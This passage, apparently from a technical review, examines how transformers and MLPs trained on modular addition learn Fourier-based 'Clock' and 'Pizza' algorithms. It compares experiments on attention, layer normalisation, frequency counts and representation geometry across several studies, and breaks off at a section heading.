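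In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) kept the usual loss but rewrote the calculation so that the small terms are not lost. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy with the standard version fell from 61% to 23% when the logits reached the precision limit. With the corrected version, it kept rising to 85%.

This fault may not fully explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformers failed. They computed the loss with 64-bit numbers, which raises the limit on the gap from about 16.6 to about 36.7, by Barron and colleagues' figures. The collapse would have come later, but possibly still before the network generalised. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments with 40% of the pairs, the MLPs did not grok even with 64-bit precision. A fair comparison of the architectures would use the same loss, precision and training pairs for both.

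### Other networks and later judgements

Nanda and colleagues trained four other networks of the same design, and each used three or four key frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. The loss was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the key frequencies from the logits raised it to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

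They also varied the share of training pairs, the modulus, the number of layers and the regularisation, and concluded that every network that generalised with weight decay used some version of the algorithm. Some networks fit the description better than others. In five of six one-layer networks trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs, the sum of cosines explained more than 91% of the variance in the logits. In the sixth, which used only frequencies 38 and 41, it explained 63.9%, although test accuracy was above 99.95%. Networks trained with a dropout of 0.2 used eight or nine frequencies, and the cosines explained 71% to 74% of the variance.

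The checks on other networks cover the embedding, W_L, the logits and the neurons' combined output. The account of the four heads and the fits to individual neurons come from the main network alone. Another network could produce the same logits while dividing the computation differently between attention and ReLU, and these coarser checks would not detect the difference.

Descriptions of the result are often less cautious. The paper's abstract says that the researchers fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, still describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. But Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that fully understanding how transformers add modulo p remained challenging, particularly in theory.

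Nanda has since said that the work proves researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but that people often overrate it and that some details of even this small model remained unclear. Nanda also thinks that grokking is fragile and appears only with carefully chosen settings, and that even a one-layer language model is far harder to interpret. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up that Nanda co-wrote, also acknowledges that the Fourier methods are specific to this task. Nanda did hope that the algorithm would prove relevant to how language models add.

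## Experiments that vary attention and other parts of the transformer

To find out which parts of a network are responsible for its solution, researchers have to change one part, train again and compare. Zhong and colleagues did this with attention. Their main examples are two one-layer transformers for addition modulo 59. Model A has constant attention, so each head adds the vectors of the two numbers with fixed, equal weights. Model B has ordinary learned attention. Both have width 128, four heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no layer normalisation.

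### The Clock and the Pizza

Both algorithms first place a and b on a circle, at the angles θa and θb. The Clock, Nanda and colleagues' Fourier multiplication, then multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles. Its logit for c is cos(θ(a + b − c)).

The Pizza does not multiply the inputs. Its steps after the embedding are:

1. Average the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at cos(θ(a − b)/2) · (cos(θ(a + b)/2), sin(θ(a + b)/2)).
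2. Use absolute values to double the midpoint's angle and remove the sign of the first factor. This gives |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · (cos θ(a + b), sin θ(a + b)).
3. Compare the result with the angle θc of each candidate, as in the Clock.

The logit for c is then

|cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos(θ(a + b − c))

A clock face with p = 12 shows why averaging works. The midpoint of 2 and 3 lies in the direction of 2.5. So does the midpoint of 1 and 4, but closer to the centre. 7 and 10 add up to 17, which is also 5 modulo 12, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction. The midpoints of all pairs with the answer 5 therefore lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the region around it forms two opposite slices of the pizza.

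Step 2 works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons can produce absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a circle of 12 numbers, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but for p = 59 the factor |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| still falls as low as 0.027.

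### Telling the two models apart

One of the two measures Zhong and colleagues used, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. For a given pair and candidate answer c, it is the cosine similarity between the gradients of that answer's logit with respect to the two embeddings. They averaged this over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

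In an ideal Clock with one frequency, this similarity is cos(θ(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model B is therefore only roughly a Clock by this measure. Model A's score is less informative, because constant attention almost guarantees it. If b did not also reach the neurons directly, the two gradients would be identical whatever the network had learned.

Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the typical spread of this logit among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A score near 0 means that the difference accounts for nearly all the variation. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for the Clock, and they go by distance irrelevance when the two measures disagree.

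(One sentence in the paper, at the start of its fourth section, swaps the labels and presents Model A as the Clock and Model B as the Pizza. The measurements and the rest of the text have them the other way round.)

Zhong and colleagues also tested single circles with a method they call circle isolation, which replaces the embedding with two of its principal components. With one circle, Model A was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With the six leading components it reached 91.4%, while Model B reached 100%. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Its correct logits varied with a + b, which the Clock does not predict, and they suspect that the final comparison with c becomes imprecise when the other circles are missing.

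For each of Model A's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the isolated logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The formulas differ only in the factor |cos(θ(a − b)/2)|, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in perfect Pizza logits. The 99% figure, together with the failures at particular values of a − b, is therefore better evidence for the Pizza formula than the 75% figure.

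Each main circle also had a partner at twice its frequency. Numbers on opposite sides of the main circle are close together on the partner, which adds approximately

−cos(θ(a − b)) · cos(θ(a + b − c))

to the logits. This supports the correct answer most strongly where the main circle is weakest. It needs no nonlinear function, because at twice the frequency the midpoint already has the angle θ(a + b). The partners hardly matter in the finished network, which keeps 99.7% accuracy without them. After 600 steps of training another constant-attention network, removing a similar circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. The double-frequency waves that Yip and colleagues found play the same role.

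### The Pizza as a case of the MLP formula

The Pizza's extra factor follows from the periodic solution when a and b share an input table. A neuron with the phase φ for both numbers has the output phase 2φ and, as before, the preactivation

2 cos(θ(a − b)/2) · cos(θ(a + b)/2 + φ)

Suppose first that the neuron squares this. The square is

2 cos²(θ(a − b)/2) · [1 + cos(θ(a + b) + 2φ)]

Multiplying by the output weight cos(θc + 2φ) and averaging over all phases removes every term that still contains φ. What remains is

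cos²(θ(a − b)/2) · cos(θ(a + b − c))

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* derives the same factor for each neuron and identifies it as the Pizza's weak point. This factor also causes the false peaks at 2a and 2b described earlier.

With ReLU, doubling the preactivation doubles the activation instead of quadrupling it, so the factor is not squared. Its sign also drops out, because reversing the sign of the preactivation is the same as shifting φ by half a turn, which shifts the output phase 2φ by a full turn. The average becomes

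(2/3π) · |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos(θ(a + b − c))

This equals the Pizza algorithm's logit, up to a constant. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it can only approximate the average, which is why Yip and colleagues describe the process as numerical integration.

If the phases for a and b are independent, the average is the periodic solution's usual wave, which does not depend on a − b. In the table, s stands for |cos(θ(a − b)/2)|.

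| Input phases | Activation | Average logit per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Squaring | s² · cos(θ(a + b − c)) |
| Equal | ReLU | 0.212 · s · cos(θ(a + b − c)) |
| Independent | Squaring | 0.5 · cos(θ(a + b − c)) |
| Independent | ReLU | 0.135 · cos(θ(a + b − c)) |

The last two rows have the form of Clock logits, so an MLP can produce them without attention or products in its preactivations.

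The weights that Zhong and colleagues printed for one MLP allow a direct check of the equal-phase case. This MLP adds the two embeddings and has two hidden layers. Removing the second ReLU left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, so the network works like an MLP with one hidden layer whose output weights are a product of two matrices.

For one of its circles, the paper lists the weights of 44 neurons. Each neuron's two input weights form a vector of length A and angle φ. Under the phase rule, the neuron's output weight along a fixed direction should be proportional to cos(2φ + constant), with the same constant for every neuron. The paper does not test this, but A · cos(2φ + 2) reproduces all 44 output weights, which range from −1.42 to 1.44, to within 0.14. In this network, the individual weights of the Pizza therefore follow the MLP formula with shared phases. The main difference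 is that all 44 neurons have small positive biases, while the formula has none.

### Adding and concatenating embeddings

The derivation also helps explain the results for plain MLPs in the appendix to Zhong and colleagues' paper. One-hidden-layer networks that concatenated the embeddings generally had very high distance irrelevance, and their embeddings were more often non-circular. Networks that added the embeddings depended more on a − b, and those with a second hidden layer were even more Pizza-like.

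Concatenation lets a neuron's two phases differ, while adding embeddings from a shared table forces them to be equal. This does not explain why the adding networks behaved the same way even with separate tables.

A likely reason is that the two tables put their circles in the same plane. Every neuron of a given frequency then has the same difference between its two phases, so the neurons still share their weak pairs, but at a shifted value of a − b. Zhong and colleagues saw this in transformers with separate tables. The two circles were often aligned, and in one Pizza network they were slightly rotated relative to each other, which moved the strongest logits away from pairs with a = b.

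### What measures of the output can miss

*On the geometry and topology of representations* later recomputed both measures over all combinations of a, b and c in hundreds of networks. MLPs that add their embeddings and MLPs that concatenate them were at opposite extremes. Transformers with constant attention and those with learned attention fell in between and overlapped, and neither measure always separated the two. The paper concluded that the measures reflect whether the input phases are equal, and that transformers with either kind of attention have the same geometry.

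An MLP that concatenates its inputs and has no attention also has high distance irrelevance and asymmetric gradients, so neither property can show that attention multiplied the inputs.

The definition of the Pizza has a similar limitation. Zhong and colleagues define it by a pattern shared by a family of logit functions, not by the circuit that produces the pattern. They proved that any symmetric combination of single waves in a and b contains the factor cos(θ(a − b)/2), so many different circuits could produce this pattern. To determine which circuit a network uses, one has to examine its weights or activations.

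The number of frequencies also affects what can be learned from the logits. With three circles, the correct logit depends strongly on a − b. If a Pizza network instead used all 29 frequencies for p = 59 with equal strength, changing the difference from one nonzero value to another would only reorder the 29 factors, because 59 is prime. The correct logit would be the same for every pair with a ≠ b and higher only for a = b, so the usual striped pattern would disappear even though every neuron still worked the same way.

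### The attention rate

To study the range between Models A and B, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and constant attention. If M is the matrix of learned attention weights and J a matrix of ones, the network uses

M′ = r · M + (1 − r) · J

where r is the attention rate. Constant attention corresponds to r = 0 and ordinary attention to r = 1. In the two-token design, let δⱼ again be head j's departure from an even split. Apart from the direct path for b and constant terms, the head contributes

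(1 − r/2) · [gᵢⱼ(a) + gᵢⱼ(b)] + r · δⱼ(a, b) · [gᵢⱼ(a) − gᵢⱼ(b)]

to neuron i. The attention rate thus directly scales the product term, which an MLP with one hidden layer cannot reproduce.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of width 128 with random attention rates, and others in which the width also varied, between 32 and 512. As the attention rate rose, distance irrelevance went from low to high and gradients went from symmetric to asymmetric, which they interpret as a transition from Pizza to Clock. In their plots of attention rate against width, the boundary between the two was nearly a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher rate to cross it. They drew the boundary at a distance irrelevance of 0.6 and a gradient symmetricity of 98%, so networks near it could be classified differently under other thresholds.

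Their explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight remains a single number. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because a wider network in their design also has wider heads and more hidden neurons, and any of these changes could move the boundary.

The fixed-width runs are good evidence that attention affects the output pattern, because the attention rate was the only part of the design that was changed. They are weaker evidence about how it does so, because two possible mechanisms would both make the logits depend less on a − b. Attention might multiply the two numbers, as in the Clock, or its uneven weights might let different neurons treat a and b differently, as independent phases do in an MLP.

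Learned attention does not always produce a Clock. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues obtained a transformer of width 1,024 with fully learned attention, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. In another transformer with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. Attention makes a Clock-like output more likely, but width and training time also matter.

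The choice of which networks to plot may also distort the comparison between attention rates. The main plots include only runs that reached 100% validation accuracy and had circular embeddings. Just 34.31% of the trained one-layer transformers were circular, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. They also found non-circular networks at low attention rates, so the filter may remove different shares of runs at different rates. When they included the non-circular runs, the plots became noisier.

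The test for circularity is strict. For each of the first four principal components of the embedding, it measures the largest share that a single frequency explains, and it requires these shares to average at least 99.5%. A principal component can mix two equally strong frequencies, so an embedding made entirely of pure sine waves could fail the test. Some of the excluded networks may therefore be closer to the periodic solution than the label "non-circular" suggests.

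### Moving layer normalisation

Besides attention, a transformer can have layer normalisation, which the MLP also lacks. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) placed it at different points in a one-layer transformer with p = 113. The transformer had the same width, number of heads and number of neurons as Nanda and colleagues' model. They trained each main design from five random starts for 10,000 steps on 30% of the pairs.

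| Inputs that layer normalisation rescales | Effect on generalisation |
|---|---|
| None | Slowest of the four main designs |
| All attention inputs | Slightly faster than none |
| All attention inputs and the MLP input | Faster still |
| MLP input only | Fastest |
| Attention values only | Faster than none, slower than MLP input only |
| Queries and keys only | No generalisation within 10,000 steps |

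Queries and keys determine the attention weights, and the heads pass on the values. How fast a design fitted its training pairs did not predict how soon it would generalise.

To explain the effect on the MLP, Singh and colleagues tracked the training loss of a network without normalisation and, at each step, calculated what the loss would be if the MLP's input vectors all had length 1. Setting the lengths to 1 raised the loss sharply while the network was memorising, but the difference shrank when the network began to generalise. They concluded that the network uses the length of these vectors as a shortcut for memorisation, and that normalising the MLP input blocks this shortcut.

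Normalising only the queries and keys made attention more concentrated. Singh and colleagues argue that this prevents the heads from combining information about both numbers. Their account assumes that attention does the trigonometry, but in Nanda and colleagues' main network ReLU did nearly all of it at three of the five key frequencies. The point about combining information does not depend on this assumption, because a head that attends almost entirely to a passes on very little about b.

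The position of normalisation changed how quickly periodic embeddings appeared, but all four main designs ended with them. Both the Clock and the Pizza use periodic embeddings, so this result does not show which output pattern each design learned.

Normalisation might even hide the dependence on a − b that distinguishes the Pizza's logits from the Clock's. With constant attention and a single frequency, the length of the averaged vector is proportional to |cos(θ(a − b)/2)|. Dividing the vector by its length before the MLP would cancel that factor and leave Clock-like logits, without any multiplication in attention. In a real network, the other frequencies and the fixed vector at "=" would make the cancellation incomplete. Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving normalisation out.

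### Fixing attention and vector length

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) tested fixed attention in networks with layer normalisation, also using one-layer transformers with p = 113. Each head always gave one third of its attention to each of the three tokens. All ten runs reached 100% test accuracy, and training and test accuracy rose together. With learned attention, the same design took about 54,000 steps on average to generalise at a low learning rate and 7,800 at a higher one. The fixed-attention runs also used a different optimiser setting, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but they show that a transformer can learn the task reliably with fixed attention.

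In another experiment with learned attention, Yildirim rescaled the residual stream to length 1 before and after each part of the network and limited the size of the logits. Without weight decay, these networks generalised after about 2,500 steps at the low learning rate. Limiting the logits alone did not remove the delay before generalisation, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that vector length supports memorisation. The two constraints together do not simply make training easier, because they prevented generalisation in all ten runs on a different task, combining permutations of five objects.

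The networks that learned quickly still used waves. When Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in the logits, accuracy stayed above 99% in the successful designs. Yildirim interprets the Pizza as a fragmented solution that relies on memorisation, and suggests that fixing the vector length steers the network towards the Clock. The frequency test cannot confirm this, because both algorithms pass it. This description of the Pizza is also hard to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues' results. Their Pizza networks answered every held-out pair correctly, and constant attention, one of Yildirim's two remedies for memorisation, favoured the Pizza.

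## Surveys of hundreds of trained networks

Zhong and colleagues' results left two ways that learned attention could make a transformer's logits depend less on a − b. It could multiply the two numbers, or it could give a neuron different phases for a and b. These mechanisms would produce different preactivations, which researchers based mainly at McGill University have since measured in large numbers of trained networks. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, McCracken and colleagues concluded that MLPs and transformers all carry out the same abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, which largely the same researchers published at ICLR 2026, goes further, concluding that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice.

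### Simple neurons and remapping

McCracken and colleagues adapted Gromov's formula to networks with a trained embedding by multiplying the embedding with each neuron's input weights. A simple neuron of frequency f then has these composed weights:

from a: cos(2πf(a − s)/p)

from b: cos(2πf(b − t)/p)

to the logit for c: α · cos(2πf(c − s − t)/p)

The neuron responds most strongly to a = s and b = t, and it most strongly supports their sum as the output. Apart from the height α, this is the periodic solution, including its phase rule. The survey's fits test only the preactivations, though. For the outputs, the paper shows how groups of neurons contribute to the logits in a few example networks.

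Neurons of different frequencies look unrelated when one plots them over 0, 1, 2 and so on. Remapping removes this difference by changing the order of the numbers. Frequency 15, which occurs in Zhong and colleagues' Model A, is an easy case with p = 59. Going from 0 to 1 turns the wave by 91.5 degrees, so its value drops from 1 to about −0.03. Going from 0 to 4 turns it by one full cycle and 6.1 degrees, and the value is still 0.99. If one lists the numbers as 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, modulo 59, the wave completes exactly one cycle. The step is 4 because 4 × 15 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 1. (The definition printed in the paper applies the step in the wrong direction, which would turn frequency 15 into 11.)

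Multiplying every number by 4 only reorders the addition table, so the frequency of a single neuron is an arbitrary label. After remapping to frequency 1, a neuron from an MLP and neurons from Models A and B looked nearly identical. But each frequency needs a different multiplier, so when a network has several frequencies, one remapping cannot bring them all to 1. The ratios between the frequencies affect the margin, and remapping does not change them.

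### Approximate cosets

Here, a coset is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by some factor of the modulus. Suppose the modulus is 66 and a neuron has a wave of frequency 11. Adding 6 to a number moves the wave by one full cycle, so the wave has the same value at all 11 numbers in the coset 0, 6, 12, …, 60.

With a modulus of 67, adding 6 leaves the wave 5.4 degrees short of a full cycle. Its value is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12, so the neuron can now distinguish these numbers, but only slightly. McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for all the numbers within a limited number of steps of a centre, where the step is the one used in remapping. The wave is positive at 33 numbers for both moduli. For 66 they form three exact cosets, and for 67 they are the numbers within 16 steps of 0.

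The paper proves that a simple neuron in the first layer is active on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. This holds if b is fixed, since the values of a that activate the neuron then lie together in the remapped order. But the neuron responds to every answer, because cos A + cos B is positive for about half of the pairs with any given answer. The strength of the response depends on the answer. With waves of height 1, the average activation is about 0.64 for the answer that activates the neuron most and falls almost to zero for answers on the opposite side of the circle.

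The proof also comes with a remark that any sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. So once we know a neuron is sinusoidal, calling its active set an approximate coset adds no prediction about it.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets one find a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainder modulo 7 is 3, the candidates are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If the remainder modulo 13 is 10, they are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10.

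The approximate version replaces the lists with waves:

1. Choose a number of random frequencies that grows like the logarithm of p.
2. For each frequency, make neurons whose phases pick out different approximate cosets.
3. Add up their support for each candidate answer and choose the highest.

The frequencies together rule out wrong answers, so the method also works for prime moduli, where the exact theorem does not help. Its logits are the same sum of waves cos(θ(a + b − c)) that Gromov's formula and the Clock produce.

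When the modulus has factors, networks often learned just one frequency that shares a factor with it, along with others that do not. McCracken and colleagues had expected them to learn the exact theorem. Over 100,000 random starts, MLPs learned all frequencies about equally often for 91 = 7 × 13 and for the prime 89. For 66, however, every architecture learned frequencies with exact cosets more often, and clusters at frequencies 22 and 33 needed fewer neurons.

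The paper counts both results as strong evidence for the approximate algorithm. It takes the preference at modulus 66 as a sign that networks tend toward the behavior described by the exact theorem, and the lack of one at modulus 91 as a sign that they do the same thing for prime and composite moduli. But the template allows either outcome, so neither result is a very strong test of it.

### Fits in networks of one to four layers

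The simple-neuron model is easier to test. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers of 1,024 neurons. They varied the learning rate and weight decay over a grid, with ten random starts at each point, and then replaced the neurons' preactivations with fitted waves. A point passed only if all ten networks kept 100% test accuracy, and a large part of the grid passed.

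Waves in a and waves in b were enough to describe the neurons in every layer of the MLPs, but only in the first layer of the transformers. Later transformer layers also needed second-order terms such as cos(θ(a + b)), and their neurons contained first-order waves, second-order waves, or a mixture. A one-layer transformer has only the first layer, so by this test its neurons resemble those of an MLP.

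The first ReLU already creates second-order terms, so finding them in deeper layers is not surprising. It is more surprising that deep MLPs can work without them. The paper suggests that transformers pass the form of the logits back to earlier layers more than MLPs do.

The model fits wide networks best. With p = 59, the researchers trained 500 networks of each architecture at widths from 512 to 16,384 neurons. Weaker secondary frequencies were most common in the narrower networks and faded as the width increased. The networks that others have studied most closely, Nanda and colleagues' main transformer and Models A and B, have 512 neurons, the width at which the model fits worst.

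About a quarter of the MLP runs with modulus 91 also contained "fine-tuning neurons", which combine several multiples of one frequency. In the example the paper examines, deleting whole clusters of them barely affected accuracy. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of compositional arithmetic, offers limited outside support. The preactivations of the one neuron it plots, from its model's second-layer MLP, nearly match Gromov's formula at frequency 11.

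McCracken and colleagues also say they have explained the non-circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues could not explain. In an MLP with frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42, two principal components of the same frequency traced a circle, while two of different frequencies traced a more complicated curve. Mixing frequencies in this way accounts for the shapes in the plots, but not for every network that failed Zhong and colleagues' circularity test, because that test examines each component separately and a network with one frequency per component would pass it.

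### How many frequencies a network learns

The most useful result for comparing the architectures is the number of frequencies each network learned. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs on moduli from 59 to 66 with the same number of neurons per layer, learning rate, weight decay and share of pairs used for training. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer learned all of the roughly p/2 possible frequencies. Those with a trainable embedding or more hidden layers learned only a handful. Attention alone therefore cannot explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used so few frequencies.

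Other work supports the count for one-hot networks. The p = 23 network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* contained all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) trained two-layer networks on a generalised version of the task, adding lists of numbers in which each position has its own modulus. The neurons were again spread evenly over all the non-trivial frequencies.

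Nobody has established why an embedding has this effect. The embedding has 128 dimensions and all 29 frequencies for p = 59 take up only 58, so lack of space is not the reason. Weight decay is a plausible cause. Penalising the squared entries of two matrices amounts to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product. This favours products of low rank, and each frequency adds two to the rank. McCracken and colleagues did not test this explanation.

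For MLPs with embeddings and for both kinds of transformer, the number of frequencies grew roughly like the logarithm of the modulus, over moduli from single digits to about 4,000 or 5,000. The curve does not isolate the effect of the modulus, because the researchers also changed the learning rate, the width and the share of training pairs. In the MLPs, they also reduced weight decay by a factor of 10,000 from the smallest modulus to the largest. Networks with more neurons learned somewhat fewer frequencies, so width affects the count too.

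The learning rule also affects how many frequencies a network relies on. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks trained with different learning rules at p = 31. All of them relied on a small set of input frequencies, but networks trained with one of the rules relied on more frequencies. A difference of a few frequencies between an MLP and a transformer is therefore weak evidence that the architectures differ.

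### A bound on the number of frequencies

McCracken and colleagues also estimated how many frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin. Suppose that m random frequencies each contribute a wave of height 1, so that the correct answer scores m. The theorem states that, with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm if

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

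For p = 113, this gives:

| Required gap, as a share of m | Probability | Right-hand side | Frequencies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.156 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 15.1 | 16 |

The middle row uses the δ that makes the right-hand side exactly ln p. The paper highlights this case because it agrees with the number of clusters in networks with moduli 89 and 91. But the answer varies fourfold in this table depending on δ and ρ, and the paper says it is unclear which values describe real networks. The proof is also heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak.

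Nanda and colleagues' main transformer does better than the bound predicts. With equal heights, its five frequencies leave a gap of 2.41, or 0.48 of the total. By the formula, it would take 11 random frequencies to have an even chance of a gap that large. The bound may be loose, or training may tend to produce combinations of frequencies that give large gaps.

There is some evidence that the frequencies a network learns are not a random draw. In the MLPs with modulus 91, a network that had learned frequency 2 was less likely to have learned 1 or 4 as well, possibly because a frequency and its double tend to favour some of the same wrong answers.

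One frequency is enough for correct answers, and the theorem concerns only the size of the margin. Because more frequencies give an even better margin, the theorem does not predict that a network will stop at a logarithmic number. It shows why a handful can be enough but does not explain the effect of the embedding.

### Discs and tori

*On the geometry and topology of representations* examines all the neurons of one frequency together, as a cluster. For each pair (a, b), the preactivations of the neurons in a cluster are the coordinates of a point, and the p² points form a shape. The study compares this shape in four architectures with p = 59, all with a shared trainable embedding: an MLP that adds the two embeddings, an MLP that concatenates them, a one-layer transformer with constant attention, and a one-layer transformer with learned attention.

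For simple neurons, the phases determine the shape. If a neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, its preactivation is

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ) = cos φ · (cos θa + cos θb) − sin φ · (sin θa + sin θb)

Every neuron in the cluster has the same two brackets but weights them differently. The cluster's preactivations therefore all depend on two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle. These sums fill a disc, as in the first step of the Pizza algorithm.

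If the phases for a and b are independent, the neurons need the four numbers cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. Each pair (a, b) then keeps both of its angles, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc.

Gromov's formula, with its independent phases, belongs to the torus case. A transformer with constant attention and no direct path for b has a single table per neuron and belongs to the disc case. It is still open which case applies to transformers with learned attention.

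Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For the clusters shown, two components together explained more than 99% of the variance in the adding MLP and both transformers, while in the concatenating MLP four components explained about 25% each. The two transformers were Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B, so even their standard example of a Clock has a cluster that looks like a Pizza's disc.

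These percentages show how closely a neuron's two phases match. For simple neurons whose phases are spread around the circle, the first two components explain a share of (1 + m)/2, where m is the average cosine of the difference between a neuron's two phases. A share of 99% means that the two phases typically differ by about 11 degrees. Independent phases would give a share of 50%.

### Phases and holes

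For the larger survey, the researchers recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. After remapping, a neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b. Most neurons in the adding MLPs and both kinds of transformer peaked on or near this diagonal, while the peaks in the concatenating MLPs were widely scattered.

They compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only if two distributions are the same. The table also includes the distances for Zhong and colleagues' two measures, taken from an appendix.

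| Comparison | Position of the peaks | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.0237 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding MLP and constant attention | 0.0968 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding MLP and learned attention | 0.1239 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Concatenating MLP and constant attention | 0.1987 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Concatenating MLP and learned attention | 0.1723 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
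| Adding and concatenating MLPs | 0.2889 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The peak positions are much more similar between the two kinds of transformer than between either transformer and either MLP, though every difference is statistically significant. The transformer with learned attention is slightly closer to the concatenating MLP than the one with constant attention is, so learned attention lets the phases for a and b differ slightly.

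Several details of the survey are inconsistent, though none of this changes the order of the distances. The main text gives a total of 703 networks across the four architectures, but two appendices give 703 for each, which would make 2,812. The larger total is more likely, since 703 is not divisible by four. The paper also gives two values for the distance between the two kinds of transformer (0.0237 and 0.0338) and two for the number of neurons in each network (1,024 and 512).

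The training settings are a bigger problem. The transformers with learned attention had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with constant attention, and the MLPs had four times the weight decay of the transformers with learned attention. Zhong and colleagues' runs at a fixed width changed only the attention rate. In this survey, the effect of attention can't be separated from the effects of learning rate and weight decay, which could have made the networks either more or less alike.

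A further test used Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids in a shape. They are 1, 0 and 0 for a disc, 1, 1 and 0 for a circle, and 1, 2 and 1 for a torus. The researchers estimated them for 100 random starts of each model with one, two and three layers. The first layer was mostly a disc in the adding MLPs and both kinds of transformer, and a torus in the concatenating MLPs. The logits formed a ring in all four architectures. Some logits registered as discs, but in every case that the researchers checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole.

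### Does the Clock occur?

An ideal Clock would give the neurons cos θ(a + b) and sin θ(a + b), so all pairs with the same answer would fall on one point of a circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* points out that its theorem rules this out, but it does so by assuming simple neurons, which by definition contain no wave in a + b. Measuring the phases cannot test this assumption, because the measurement relies on the same model. The evidence against the Clock therefore has to come from the fits, the principal components and the missing holes.

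That is good evidence against the ideal Clock. If attention had already added the angles, the first layer would show a ring, but it usually shows a disc. The replacement test also showed that simple waves preserve accuracy in the first layer of transformers.

The evidence against partial multiplication is weaker. A head with constant attention returns the midpoint between two points on the embedding's circle, while uneven weights move the output elsewhere on the straight line between them. Even when the weights depend on both numbers, the result still lies inside the circle and has two dimensions. Two networks can therefore both show a disc with no hole but place the same pairs of numbers at different points in it.

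An appendix to the study reports second-order waves in some first-layer neurons of transformers with learned attention, in addition to the simple ones. It describes attention as a non-linear layer too weak to produce such waves in every neuron. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' main network, where only two of the four heads form products.

Zhong and colleagues separated Models A and B by their gradients and logits, and did not define the algorithms by first-layer preactivations. The large differences in gradients and logits remain even when both models have a similar disc.

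The study replies that the two measures only detect whether neurons have different phases for a and b. It argues that transformers with learned attention vary widely on both measures, depending on how far their neurons move from the diagonal and how well their frequencies complement each other. The study thereby concedes that learned attention changes the output.

The appendix overstates the similarity between the two kinds of transformer by calling them very close under all metrics. Its table gives a distance of 0.775 for gradient symmetricity and labels it a very strong difference. The appendix also says that the transformers are far from vector addition, while the main text describes them as nearly the same as the MLP that adds vectors.

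In a related abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make the more defensible claim that both kinds of transformer contain both motifs, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in later layers and the logits. For one-layer transformers, this claim fits both groups' measurements.

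### How much a shared description explains

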